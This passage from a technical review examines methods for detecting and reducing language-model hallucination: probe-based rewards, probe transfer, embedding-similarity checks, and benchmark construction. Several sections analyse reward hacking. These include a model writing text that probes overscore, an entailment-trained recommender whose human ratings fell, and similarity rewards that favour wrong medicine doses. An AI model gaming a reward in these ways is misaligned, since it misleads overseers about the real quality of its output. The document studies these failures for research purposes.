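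### Training a model on its own features

Researchers can also use probes to train the model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probe scores as rewards to teach Google's Gemma-3-12B to repair its own claims. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and "features" are concepts that a probe can read from activations. Their method works like this:

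1. The model writes a long answer, which typically contains more than 60 checkable claims.
2. One probe finds where each claim starts and ends. A second estimates the probability that the claim is false, and the system selects claims that score 0.7 or more.
3. In a separate prompt, the model chooses to maintain, retract or correct a selected claim and writes a short passage that does so. A retraction withdraws a specific detail, while a correction also has to replace it with the right one.
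4. A frozen copy of the original model processes the passage, and another probe reads the copy's activations. There is one probe for retractions, which estimates whether the passage withdraws the right detail, and one for corrections, which estimates whether it fixes the error without adding a new one.
5. Reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty, makes passages with high scores more probable.

The frozen copy also answers a few simple questions about each passage. An unreadable passage gets a reward of −0.2 and a vague one gets 0. Otherwise the reward comes from the probe, capped at 0.95 for corrections and 0.65 for retractions, which are easier to learn. The team also adjusted the rewards during training to aim for 60% corrections and 40% retractions. The rules they describe include no positive reward for maintaining a claim.

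The probes read a frozen copy of the model because training changes the model's own activations. If the probes read those, the model could raise its reward by changing its activations without improving its text. With a frozen copy, it can raise its reward only by changing its text, although it might still learn to write text that the probes score too highly, which is a form of reward hacking.

The system also uses the probes after training. When a probe flags a claim, the model writes 32 possible responses. The system finds the most common type of action among them and picks the highest-scoring response of that type. It inserts this response into the answer, and the model continues writing from there. The inserted text usually starts with a phrase such as "actually, let me check that". The false claim stays in the text, followed by its retraction or correction.

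In one example, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked a Siemens bid for Alstom's rail signalling business in 2005. The inserted text retracted this claim, saying that the model wasn't aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005 and that the user should check the source. The Commission blocked the two companies' merger in 2019, so the retraction counted as successful.

### What the 58% reduction consists of

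The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The table breaks this down using averages over three training runs.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Total reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, with text inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
| After allowing for the claims that the inserted text resolves | 7.4 | 58% |

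Training accounts for only 10 points of the reduction when nothing is inserted. This is the fairest figure to compare with the results of rewards based on checked facts, because those also produce a model that works on its own. The binary retrieval-augmented reward cut long-form hallucination in Qwen3-8B by 39%, though on different tests. But Qwen3-8B also made fewer than half as many claims in its biographies after training, while Gemma's claims per answer hardly changed, from 63.6 to 63.4. A judge model preferred the trained Gemma model's answers 50.9% of the time, so they were probably neither better nor worse overall.

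The largest part, 35 points, comes from placing the corrections in the running text. Once an answer contains a few retractions and corrections, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of it. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the inserted text teaches the model to be more careful. The total number of claims fell by about 7%, to 59.1 per answer, which is far too little to explain the fall in false claims.

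Much of this effect doesn't depend on the new training. The original Gemma, with the same probes and its own inserted text, achieved a total reduction of about 31%. Training accounts for most of the remaining 27 points, since choosing from 32 responses instead of writing one adds only a point or two.

The last 13 points come from the claims that the inserted text corrects. The probes caught 56% of the false claims in these answers. Of these claims, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. It also made some new mistakes. For example, when an answer gave a false title for a memoir by the comedian Marc Maron, the attempted correction stated that he had never published a book, although he has published several.

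The trained model also gave up true claims too easily. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model maintained it 29–44% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. This is to be expected if maintaining a claim earns no reward. The trained model gave up about 0.9 true claims per answer this way and resolved about 3.1 false ones, for a net gain of 2.2. The 13-point figure already subtracts the lost true claims.

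The inserted text also derailed the answer in about 3% of cases. In an answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model wrongly retracted its claim to know of such a case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. The preference test covered only answers without insertions, so it doesn't show whether readers would accept about six interruptions in a typical answer.

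### How outside evidence enters through the labels

The probes learned which activations go with false claims by training on judgments from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini used web search to label about 5 million claims as supported, unsupported or impossible to settle. It also graded about 660,000 retractions and corrections by the original Gemma. Because the probes predict these judgments, their rewards are partly a compressed form of the outside fact-checking that other methods use directly.

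Gemini also scored the final results, with largely the same instructions. If it systematically misjudges some kind of claim, the probes will learn the same mistake and the evaluation won't reveal it. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't report an agreement rate.

There is still some evidence that the activations contained information Gemma didn't express. Instead of using the probes, the researchers also tried asking the original Gemma to rate its own responses from 1 to 10. Choosing among 256 responses by these ratings resolved about 22% of the false claims that the system caught, while choosing by the probes resolved about 34%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made the model hallucinate more. But the probes had an advantage in this comparison, because they learned from hundreds of thousands of graded examples while Gemma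 had only a prompt.

The team also trained Gemma directly on the graded passages, without reinforcement learning. This reduced hallucination by 39% with inserted text and by about 10% without it, compared with 58% and roughly 31% for the main method. The passages therefore seem more useful for building a reward than as examples to imitate, although the researchers evaluated only one such run.

The main advantage of the probes is that they cost less. Computing the rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps took 12.43 hours on 128 chips, which cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that doing the same with Gemini would have cost $344,000, based on 32,768 responses per step and 3.5 cents for each web search. The $3,800 excludes the labels. At the same price per search, grading the 660,000 passages for the two reward probes would add about $23,000. The probes would still be roughly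 13 times cheaper, and the labels can be reused.

A method that directly changes a model's internal embeddings also relies on labels. In *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) noticed that hiding parts of an image shifts its embedding and makes a model hallucinate more. They trained models to keep each image's embedding close to the average for 100 partly hidden versions. They also moved the embeddings of the models' descriptions towards those of human-corrected descriptions and away from hallucinated ones. After a second stage that matched images with their descriptions, the models' rate of mentioning absent objects fell by 46–63%. Stability alone can't guarantee such a drop, because a stable embedding can still lead to the same error every time.

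### Whether probes work on new topics

A probe trained on labels may learn to detect something other than truth. For example, if a model's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, a probe can score well by detecting length, then fail on questions where this pattern doesn't hold.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, M R Bhandari and colleagues (2026) designed their training data to remove such shortcuts. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained the probe to tell whether that word was accurate. Each answer type appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer's length nor the added word alone predicted whether the word was accurate.

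The new probes were trained only on TriviaQA, using three small models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Their AUROC was 0.69–0.76 on new TriviaQA questions and 0.68–0.74 on questions from HaluEval, but only 0.57–0.68 on PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects. Ordinary probes did worse in five of the six tests on HaluEval and PopQA, although they had beaten the new probes on TriviaQA for two of the three models. This suggests that shortcuts explain some of the poor transfer, but the two kinds of probe also read activations at different tokens, which may account for part of the difference.

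Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much worse transfer between subject areas. They tested classifiers that use a small set of neurons that earlier work had linked to hallucination. Across five models, the average AUROC was 0.783 within a subject area but only 0.563 when they trained the classifier on one area and tested it on another. They conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature.

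That conclusion is probably too strong, because their six areas include moral judgments, the sentiment of financial news and security flaws in computer code. Misjudging the tone of a news item is a different kind of error from inventing a date. Even within the code task, AUROC was only 0.585. The results are better evidence that one detector won't catch every kind of mistake than that detectors of false facts can't transfer.

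Obeso and colleagues had more success with larger models and broader training data. Their stronger probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.91 on medical questions it had not been trained on and 0.88 on maths problems. But probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text. The gap in the other direction, on short answers, was less than 0.05.

Whether a probe detects a falsehood may depend on why the model wrote it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic falsehoods, which a model writes to agree with the user. Probes trained on every type at once did well on all of them, so the activations contain a shared signal, but a narrow training set may not reveal it. The signals for sycophantic and other falsehoods were more similar in the base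 models than in the chat models built from them. Chat training may therefore make sycophantic falsehoods harder for existing probes to detect.

Faithfulness probes have a similar problem. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests probes on HaluEval after they were trained to detect unsupported statements in another dataset, RAGTruth. AUROC was 0.84–0.94 for question answering but only 0.64–0.70 for summaries, even though the training data included summaries.

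### Whether the signal is the writer's own doubt

The probes in *Grounding Probes* read the activations of a separate "observer" model that processes the finished text, so they can test whether a detector needs the activations of the model that generated the answer. If the useful signal is uncertainty found only in the generating model's activations, probes on an observer should do much worse.

Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five models and tested each probe on text from the other four. AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. Larger models also made better detectors, regardless of which model wrote the text. Both results suggest that the probes mostly rely on the reading model's knowledge of the subject and on signs of error in the text itself.

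A second model is especially useful for repeated errors because models often don't share them. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues therefore combined a probe on the writer with a probe on a second model:

score = (1 − λ) · s_writer + λ · s_reader

They chose the weight λ that worked best on separate validation questions. For repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the writer's activations gave an AUROC of 0.825. With Llama-3.1-70B as the reader, the best weight was 0.85, and the combined score reached 0.879, barely above the 0.874 for the reader alone. With Qwen2.5-72B as the reader, the best weight was 1, so the writer's activations added nothing.

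A small reader can still help. Llama-3.2-3B alone scored slightly lower than the writer's own probe, but combining the two raised AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845. The best weight was 0.5, and the writer's activations did carry useful information in this case.

A probe on a second model is in effect a classifier on a text embedding, because the second model receives only the finished text. Unlike EAGLE's utility function and cosine similarity, the probe learns from labelled examples which directions in the embedding space are associated with error.

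## Whether embedding distance can tell a false statement from a true one

The pharmacy proposal works only if a false explanation of a medicine is further from the leaflet than a true one. With a plain distance, that depends entirely on how the encoder arranges texts. Alansari and Luqman describe embedding-based detection as robust at capturing differences in meaning, though less so on unfamiliar subjects and in languages with little training text. That is probably too generous for the errors that matter in a leaflet. Distance catches off-topic answers well, but it often misses a wrong number or a reversed instruction.

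### What an encoder's training rewards

The usual training on pairs of related texts processes many pairs at once, in a batch. For a question q and its matching passage p⁺, the other passages in the batch serve as the unrelated texts. A standard loss is

L = −ln[ exp(cos(q, p⁺)/t) / Σ exp(cos(q, p_j)/t) ]

where the sum runs over all passages in the batch, including p⁺, and t is a small positive constant. The loss is low when the question is much closer to its own passage than to the others.

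Suppose the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* came out, and the matching passage gives the year 1813. The batch also contains a passage about cats and one about interest rates. If the question has a similarity of 0.8 to its own passage and 0.1 to each of the others, the loss with t = 0.1 is about 0.002. That leaves almost nothing to improve, and the encoder could reach this loss without representing the year. If the batch also contained a copy of the right passage with the year changed to 1831, at a similarity of 0.79 to the question, the loss would rise to about 0.65, and training would push the two versions apart. But randomly chosen batches rarely contain such near copies.

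Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues that this kind of training groups texts with the same vocabulary, names and sentence structure, whether or not they are true. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, "Sydney" should lie in much the same direction from the question as "Canberra". He presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that nobody has proved it for encoders in general.

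Other training data can make an encoder more sensitive to negation. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) compares 60 encoders on pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. Those trained only on questions and answers were barely sensitive to negation, while those trained on entailment data were very sensitive to it. This is probably because entailment data include contradictions, which supply the missing near copies that differ in meaning. Encoders trained on every available kind of pair were insensitive to negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes a general-purpose encoder retrained on negated sentences, whose similarity scores correlated at 0.72 with the ratings in its test set. Insensitivity to negation therefore results from common training choices and isn't inherent to embeddings.

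### Changing one detail in a sentence

Suppose an encoder maps the sentence "*Pride and Prejudice* appeared in January 1813" to (8, 4, 1), where the first entry mostly reflects the subject, the second the phrasing and the third the year. Changing the year to 1831 gives (8, 4, −1), and the cosine similarity is (64 + 16 − 1)/81, or about 0.98. A correct paraphrase, "Austen's novel about the Bennet sisters went on sale in early 1813", keeps the subject and the year but changes the phrasing. If it maps to (8, 0, 1), its similarity to the original is about 0.90. Any similarity cutoff that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the false sentence, and a reward for similarity would favour the false sentence over the paraphrase.

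Real embeddings don't have such tidy entries, but their similarities show the same pattern. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grants, in which more funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so the encoder placed the contradiction closer than the rewording.

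In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a safety check from a working AI system. The check compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that broke the original meaning, and it caught none of them. For participants with chest tightness, one rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", and its similarity to the original was 0.96.

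All 56 scored at least 0.83, so the check could not fire at 0.60. A better cutoff would have helped little. Even when Frias tuned it on the test examples themselves, the average of the detection rates for altered and faithful rewrites was at most 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows the AUROC for each kind of change, which here is the chance that an altered instruction has a greater embedding distance from the original than a faithful rewrite does. Frias wrote the first set of examples with the system in mind and had the second set produced separately.

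| Change | First set | Second set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker obligation, such as "must" to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Missing condition | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Embedding distance was much worse at detecting changed quantities than negations. In the second set, a faithful rewrite was farther from the original than a rewrite with the wrong quantity about 93% of the time. This is the most relevant result for a pharmacy worried about doses.

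These scores are so low partly because reversing an instruction may change only one word, while a good paraphrase can change nearly all of them. Frias measured overlap as the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Overlap averaged about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. In this comparison, the restatement moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as the reversal did.

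To separate meaning from wording, Frias then built a set of examples in which faithful and unfaithful rewrites shared the same number of words with the original. The results depended heavily on the encoder, with AUROC between 0.44 and 0.82 across nine configurations. The best two distinguished a reversal from a paraphrase with an AUROC of 0.79–0.90. So good encoders represent the reversal, but in ordinary text, wording affects embedding distance much more.

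Attempts to correct for wording didn't work on new text. A check that combined similarity and word overlap scored 0.750 on the examples used to build it but 0.533, close to chance, on the separate set. An entailment classifier fell from 0.831 to 0.533. The experiments were small, with ten pairs in each category and one person's labels, so the exact figures could easily change. The basic difficulty will probably remain, because a model that explains a leaflet in plain language will also use few of the leaflet's words.

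### How Sinha tested whole responses

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, measured how well similarity detects hallucination in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers a question with relevant documents in its prompt. Hallucination here means a failure of faithfulness to those documents. His detector averages three scores, each of which is meant to be higher for a hallucination:

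- The embedding score is one minus the highest cosine similarity between the response and any source document. A revised version of the paper compares the response with single sentences instead.
- The entailment score is one minus an NLI classifier's entailment probability, with the source as the premise.
- The token score is the share of the response's content words that have little overlap with the source.

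A response with a highest similarity of 0.82, an entailment probability of 0.9 and 20% unmatched words would score (0.18 + 0.10 + 0.20)/3, or 0.16.

A score of 0.16 has no meaning by itself, so Sinha used conformal calibration to choose a threshold. This method takes a set of known hallucinations and finds the score that nearly all of them exceed. With 19 examples, the threshold for 95% coverage is their lowest score. A new hallucination is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below all the others. In general, with n examples and an allowed miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. For n = 629, the number Sinha used for HaluEval in the revised version, the threshold for 95% coverage is the 31st lowest score.

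The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, but only if new hallucinations come from the same source as the calibration examples. It also doesn't limit false positives. If a few hallucinations look very faithful, the threshold has to drop far enough to include most of them, and any faithful response above it is flagged too.

The false positive rates at the 95% target varied enormously between datasets.

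| Dataset | Where the hallucinations came from | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | Sinha swapped in answers from other documents | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 wrote biographies | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Several models answered questions and summarised texts | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote false answers | 100% |

Swapped answers are easy to detect because they concern a different subject. If a question about a novel gets an answer about a river, both the topic and the vocabulary change. On HaluEval, the threshold had to fall to 0.060. Faithful answers averaged 0.302, about five times the threshold, so the detector flagged nearly all of them. False answers averaged 0.332, only 0.03 higher. With a higher threshold, the detector would miss more false answers and still not clearly separate the two groups.

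Better encoders didn't solve the problem. Sinha reports the same failure with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Training a classifier to weight the three scores didn't help either, and the false positive rate on HaluEval stayed at 100%.

The figures for the other two datasets are less certain. The RAGTruth result is based on 65 faithful responses, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 95%. About 92% of the WikiBio texts contain hallucinations, which leaves very few faithful ones for measuring false positives. Sinha also writes that the score reverses direction on WikiBio, but the average scores he reports there contradict this.

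### Why the 100% figure overstates the case

Catching 95% of hallucinations is a hard target for any imperfect detector. If a detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for false answers and one for faithful ones, and its AUROC is 0.81, then meeting that target would mean wrongly flagging about 66% of the faithful answers. A false positive rate of 100% is worse, but the score may still carry some information.

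Sinha argues that the task is solvable because a language model did much better. He gave GPT-4o-mini the source and the response and had it reply "faithful" or "hallucination". It wrongly flagged only 7% of the faithful answers in HaluEval, but it caught only 67% of the hallucinations, so it didn't meet the 95% target either. When the embedding-based detector caught 67% of the hallucinations, it wrongly flagged about 78% of the faithful answers. This is worse than chance, since flagging 67% of all answers at random would wrongly flag about 67% of the faithful ones.

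The revised version is hard to reconcile with these figures. It gives the averaged score an AUROC of 0.81 on HaluEval, but a detector with 78% false positives at 67% coverage can't have an AUROC above about 0.74, so either the scores or the data must have changed. The revision also lists the language model's 7% as its false positive rate at 95% coverage and gives it an AUROC of 0.94. If this is the same test, as the identical confidence interval suggests, a judge that can give only two replies has an AUROC of (0.67 + 0.93)/2, or 0.80, not 0.94.

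The entailment classifier also failed the 95% test, so the failure isn't limited to embeddings. In the revised version, the classifier gave faithful answers an average entailment probability of 0.933 and false ones 0.415. Most false answers scored close to 0, but some scored close to 1. To catch 95% of the false answers, Sinha had to flag everything below 0.999, including the faithful ones.

The classifier would probably do much better with a more lenient cutoff. If we treat each entailment score as 0 or 1, these averages imply that it rejects about 58% of the false answers and 7% of the faithful ones, not far behind GPT-4o-mini's 67% and 7%. This calculation is rough, and it takes the classifier's figures from one version of the paper and the judge's coverage from the other. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent gap between entailment and "reasoning" comes from holding entailment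 to 95% coverage and GPT-4o-mini to 67%.

Cost may not be a strong reason to choose embeddings either. The revised version lists $15 per 1,000 checks for the language model and $0.10 for the three-score detector. But the earlier version lists about $0.02 for 200 checks with GPT-4o-mini, which is also about $0.10 per 1,000. The detector is still much faster, taking 12 milliseconds per response instead of 1.8 seconds, which would matter if a training run needed millions of scores.

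### Where HaluEval's false answers come from

Sinha calls the HaluEval answers "real hallucinations" and suggests that they fool the detector because training on human preferences makes models' mistakes sound plausible. However, ChatGPT didn't make these mistakes by accident. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, describe how they had it write false answers on purpose:

1. They gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and a passage of relevant knowledge.
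2. They told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect", for example by contradicting the passage or misunderstanding the question.
3. They repeated this with a second style of prompt to get another false answer.
4. ChatGPT then picked the more plausible of the two, meaning the one closest to the right answer.

In their example, the question is which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky. The right answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the false one is U.S. Highway 70.

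HaluEval also contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies that people checked, of which 19.5% included a hallucination. Li and colleagues chose requests for which ChatGPT's replies varied most, so this isn't a typical error rate. Sinha probably didn't use these replies, because his detector needs a source text and they answered general requests that didn't include one.

When ChatGPT produced the requested errors, it could see the right answer and chose something close to it, whereas a model that makes a spontaneous error because it lacks a fact has no right answer to stay close to. The selection step then favoured false answers that resemble the truth, which are harder for any similarity-based detector to catch. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, classifies HaluEval as synthetic and warns that performance on synthetic data may not carry over to natural errors. Sinha is therefore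 comparing carelessly made false answers with carefully made ones, and his explanation about preference training doesn't fit errors that a researcher requested.

HaluEval can also make detection too easy. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) scored answers only by the words they shared with the reference answer and reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Nobody could use this score as a detector in practice, because computing it requires the right answer, but it shows how much the wording distinguishes false answers from right ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers in HaluEval also tend to be longer, which is another clue. HaluEval's prompt allowed a false answer to be about five words longer than the right one.

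RAGTruth is a better test than HaluEval because its errors occurred while models were attempting their assigned task. *RAGTruth* (2024) includes categories for evident conflicts with the source, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name, and for subtle ones, in which a substituted term changes the meaning. Human annotators marked the exact words that were unsupported. Despite the small sample, Sinha's 88% on this dataset is therefore stronger evidence against embedding similarity than his 100% on HaluEval.

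Methods other than embeddings have also performed poorly. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tried 22 detectors on 500 RAGTruth responses, including probes on activations, and every one had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57. Detectors trained on thousands of labelled RAGTruth examples have done better, so the small training set may partly explain these results.

### Errors that embeddings can detect

The strongest evidence in favour of embeddings uses two angles instead of one. Marin (2025), in *Semantic Grounding Index*, an earlier paper by the same researcher as the taxonomy, suggested that a model that ignores its source tends to echo the question. His index is

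SGI = θ(r, q) / θ(r, c)

where θ(r, q) is the angle between the response and the question, and θ(r, c) is the angle between the response and the source. A response at 60° from the question and 40° from the source scores 1.5, which suggests that it used the source. One at 40° from the question and 60° from the source scores 0.67.

On 5,000 HaluEval examples, the index averaged 1.19 for faithful answers and 0.91 for false ones. AUROC averaged 0.81 across five encoders. It was 0.72 when the question and the source were close together and 0.83 when they were far apart. This difference is expected from the geometry, because two nearby reference points leave little room for the ratio to vary. AUROC was highest for long responses, at 0.89.

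The index does separate false answers from true ones, and it needs no training on labelled errors. But a good score doesn't mean that an answer is reliable, since about 65% of even the best-scoring tenth of responses were hallucinated. It is also unclear what the index detects. Most of the effect came from false answers being closer to the question, which could simply mean that they were longer and repeated more of its words.

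In his 2026 taxonomy, Marín compared pairs of correct and false HaluEval answers and found that the correct one was closer to the question in 88–97% of cases, the opposite of the pattern in the earlier paper. He also reports that similarity alone had an AUROC of 0.94 on HaluEval, higher than the index. A difference in how he prepared the data may explain the conflict, but until someone finds it, the HaluEval figures are weak support for either pattern.

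Marín's best evidence comes from false answers that a person wrote. He had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory and matched the lengths of the false and correct answers to within 20%. The table shows how often the correct answer was closer to the question, across four encoders. Guessing would give 50%.

| Source of the false answers | Correct answer closer |
| --- | --- |
| HaluEval | 88–97% |
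| Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked for plausible false answers | 73–76% |
| A person answering from memory | 69–78% |

An entailment classifier scored only 57.5% on the person's answers, so similarity did better here. But this task is easier than detection because the system only has to choose between two answers. A deployed model usually produces one answer, with nothing to compare it to.

Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of error. In subjects where an answer explains how something works, similarity identified the correct answer 87.8% of the time. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, for instance, the person wrongly described the correction of protein folding, using vocabulary from another part of biology. In subjects where answers follow a fixed template, such as programming, similarity identified the correct answer only 56.9% of the time. For example, a false description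 of a database command used the same terms and sentence structure as a correct one.

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, is harder still, because a misconception and its correction are usually about the same things. The earlier index had an AUROC of 0.48 on it. In the 2026 paper, similarity to the question scored 0.37, so false answers tended to be closer to the question than true ones. Entailment did worse, at 0.31. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.73, but Marín thinks it learned the style of the answers, since the true ones are longer and more hedged.

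He also tried learning the typical direction from a question's embedding to that of a correct answer. On claims that experts had marked as inaccurate, this method beat entailment by 0.24, with an AUROC of about 0.70, but on GPT-3's biographies it was 0.13 worse. Many errors in biographies are wrong details in otherwise suitable sentences, and replacing one birthplace with another barely changes the direction.

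Comparing individual words with the source gives a finer signal than comparing whole texts. Oblovatny (2025), in *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG*, reports competitive results from distances between the token embeddings of a prompt and a response, although the embeddings come from a language model's hidden states, not a text encoder. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, trained an encoder on RAGTruth for word-level comparison. Their method hides a word in the response, computes an embedding for the gap from the context, and looks for the most similar token in the source. It flags the word if the highest cosine similarity is below 0.68.

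On question answering, the method caught 83% of the hallucinated text, but only 41% of what it flagged was hallucinated. On summaries, it caught 38% of the hallucinated text. A standard classifier built on the same encoder caught 62% on question answering, but 67% of its flags were correct, and it had a better overall score on both tasks. When labelled errors are available, there may be little reason to use a cosine score instead of a standard classifier.

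Yamada and Arase also checked 700 words by hand. The method flagged 59 of the 71 words that added something the source didn't contain, but only 9 of the 41 that contradicted it. It also wrongly flagged 74 of 588 faithful words. The lower detection rate for contradictions makes sense, because a wrong number usually has a counterpart in the source, while an invented detail often doesn't. In one of their examples, a summary gives the number of employees as "twenty or more" and the source gives "four to fifteen". The gap where "twenty" stood closely matches the source's number, even though the numbers differ. In the pharmacy's case, such a detector would be more likely to flag an invented side effect than a wrong dose.

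## Whether a feedback signal survives being optimised

An embedding score that misses wrong doses could still help screen ordinary text if most bad answers are off topic. Training a model on the same score is riskier because it makes every kind of high-scoring response more common, including false ones that were too rare to matter before. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it stands for does not.

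Suppose a leaflet contains the instruction "Take one 5 mg tablet twice a day after food", and a model explains it in three ways:

- 70% of its explanations are correct and in plain language, such as "Have a 5 mg tablet after breakfast and another after dinner". Their similarity to the leaflet is 0.88.
- 29% describe a different medicine. Their similarity is 0.60.
- 1% copy the leaflet's sentence but change 5 mg to 50 mg. Their similarity is 0.97.

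Similarity looks like an excellent detector here. It ranks 29 of every 30 false explanations below the correct ones, an AUROC of 0.97. The table shows the result of using similarity as the reward and training until the reward and the KL penalty are in the best possible balance.

| KL coefficient β | Average similarity | Correct explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.80 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 92% |
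| 0.02 | 0.93 | 44% |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 1% |

With a strong penalty, training helps because it nearly eliminates explanations of the wrong medicine. With a weaker penalty, similarity keeps rising, but only because the wrong dose becomes more common. The reward doesn't show this, so someone has to check the doses. These similarities are invented, but Frias's results for wrong quantities show that their order is realistic.

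### A film recommender with four rewards

A Google team that overlaps with EAGLE's had already compared an entailment reward with embedding-based ones. In *Factual and Personalized Recommendations using Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, Jeong, Chow and colleagues (2023) trained small PaLM 2 models to write film pitches. Their system, P4LM, receives a film's description and the behavioural embeddings of the film and the user. A larger model, PaLM2-L, wrote the descriptions, a profile of each user's tastes and example pitches. The small models learned from these pitches before reinforcement learning.

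The researchers used four rewards:

- **Precision** is an entailment score, with the film's description as the premise and the pitch as the hypothesis.
- **Appeal** comes from a model that learned which of two pitches PaLM2-L found more convincing. If two pitches differ by 2 points, the higher one has a 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, chance of winning the comparison.
- **Personalization** comes from a similar model that also reads the user's and the film's behavioural embeddings. It learned from pairs of texts in which one was better tailored to the user.
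- **Preference relevance** uses a text encoder. It finds the statements in the user's profile that are closest to the film's description, then averages their cosine similarity to the pitch.

Personalization and preference relevance both measure how well a pitch suits the user, not whether it agrees with the film's description. These runs therefore test whether a model stays accurate when an embedding-based reward measures something other than accuracy. They don't test the pharmacy's idea of rewarding closeness to a reliable source.

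When trained on all four rewards, P4LM had an average entailment score of 0.71, compared with 0.54 for the supervised model and 0.57 for PaLM2-L. The team also trained a separate model on each reward.

| Reward | Entailment score | Human rating for precision (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (supervised model) | 0.54 | – |
| Precision (entailment) | 0.76 | 4.18 |
| Personalization | 0.47 | 4.33 |
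| Preference relevance | 0.50 | 4.44 |
| Appeal | 0.52 | 4.53 |

The embedding-based rewards made the pitches slightly less accurate, as measured by the entailment score. But the preference relevance run is a weak test of cosine similarity as a reward, because training failed to raise the preference relevance score. The trained model scored 92.5, compared with 93.1 for the supervised model, on a scale where 100 appears to be the maximum. The personalization score did rise, from −12.3 to −0.8.

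### Where human raters disagreed with the rewards

Raters read the plot, the user's profile and the pitch, then rated how strongly they agreed that everything in the pitch was grounded in the plot. The model trained on entailment had the highest entailment score but the lowest human rating, which Jeong and colleagues interpret as possible reward hacking. The other three models ranked in the same order on both measures.

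Something similar happened with appeal. The model trained on personalization had the highest appeal score of the four, 8.6, ahead of even the model trained on appeal. But human raters found its pitches the least appealing, rating them 4.05 on average, compared with 4.36 to 4.43 for the others.

The precision ratings are close, however, and come from only 200 pairs of users and films. If the reported margins are standard errors, the entailment-trained model's 4.18 is about two standard errors below 4.33 and about five below 4.53. So that model probably came last, but all four models averaged above 4 out of 5. Raters may also have been more lenient towards pitches they liked, since the model trained on appeal had the highest ratings for both appeal and precision.

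A more serious limitation is that the raters didn't score the supervised model, so the study can't show whether entailment training made the pitches less accurate or improved them by less than the score suggests. It does show that a large gain in the entailment score isn't enough to establish a gain that people would recognise. But it doesn't show that entailment rewards generally fail. When Roit and colleagues used one for news summaries, the share that human raters judged faithful doubled.

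It is unclear why people rated the entailment-trained model low. The paper's sample pitches from P4LM repeat long passages of the film's description, and Jeong and colleagues attribute this repetition to the precision reward. But copied text is grounded in the plot, so copying alone should have raised the human ratings. The classifier may instead have accepted unsupported additions, as Roit's did.

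One sample shows that this reward can also conflict with the truth. PaLM2-L's description of *Terminator 2* wrongly has a human soldier protecting John Connor. The supervised model correctly wrote that a second Terminator protects him, which contradicts the description. P4LM repeated the mistake and identified the soldier as Kyle Reese, the protector in the first film. The paper presents this pair as an example of P4LM scoring well on precision.

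### Embedding similarity as a training reward

More recent experiments have trained models directly on embedding similarity, but mostly measured preference or usefulness instead of factuality. The clearest failure is in *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to have a model imitate private documents without reading them. The reward was a generated text's average similarity to all the private documents. In one test, published medical abstracts stood in for the private documents.

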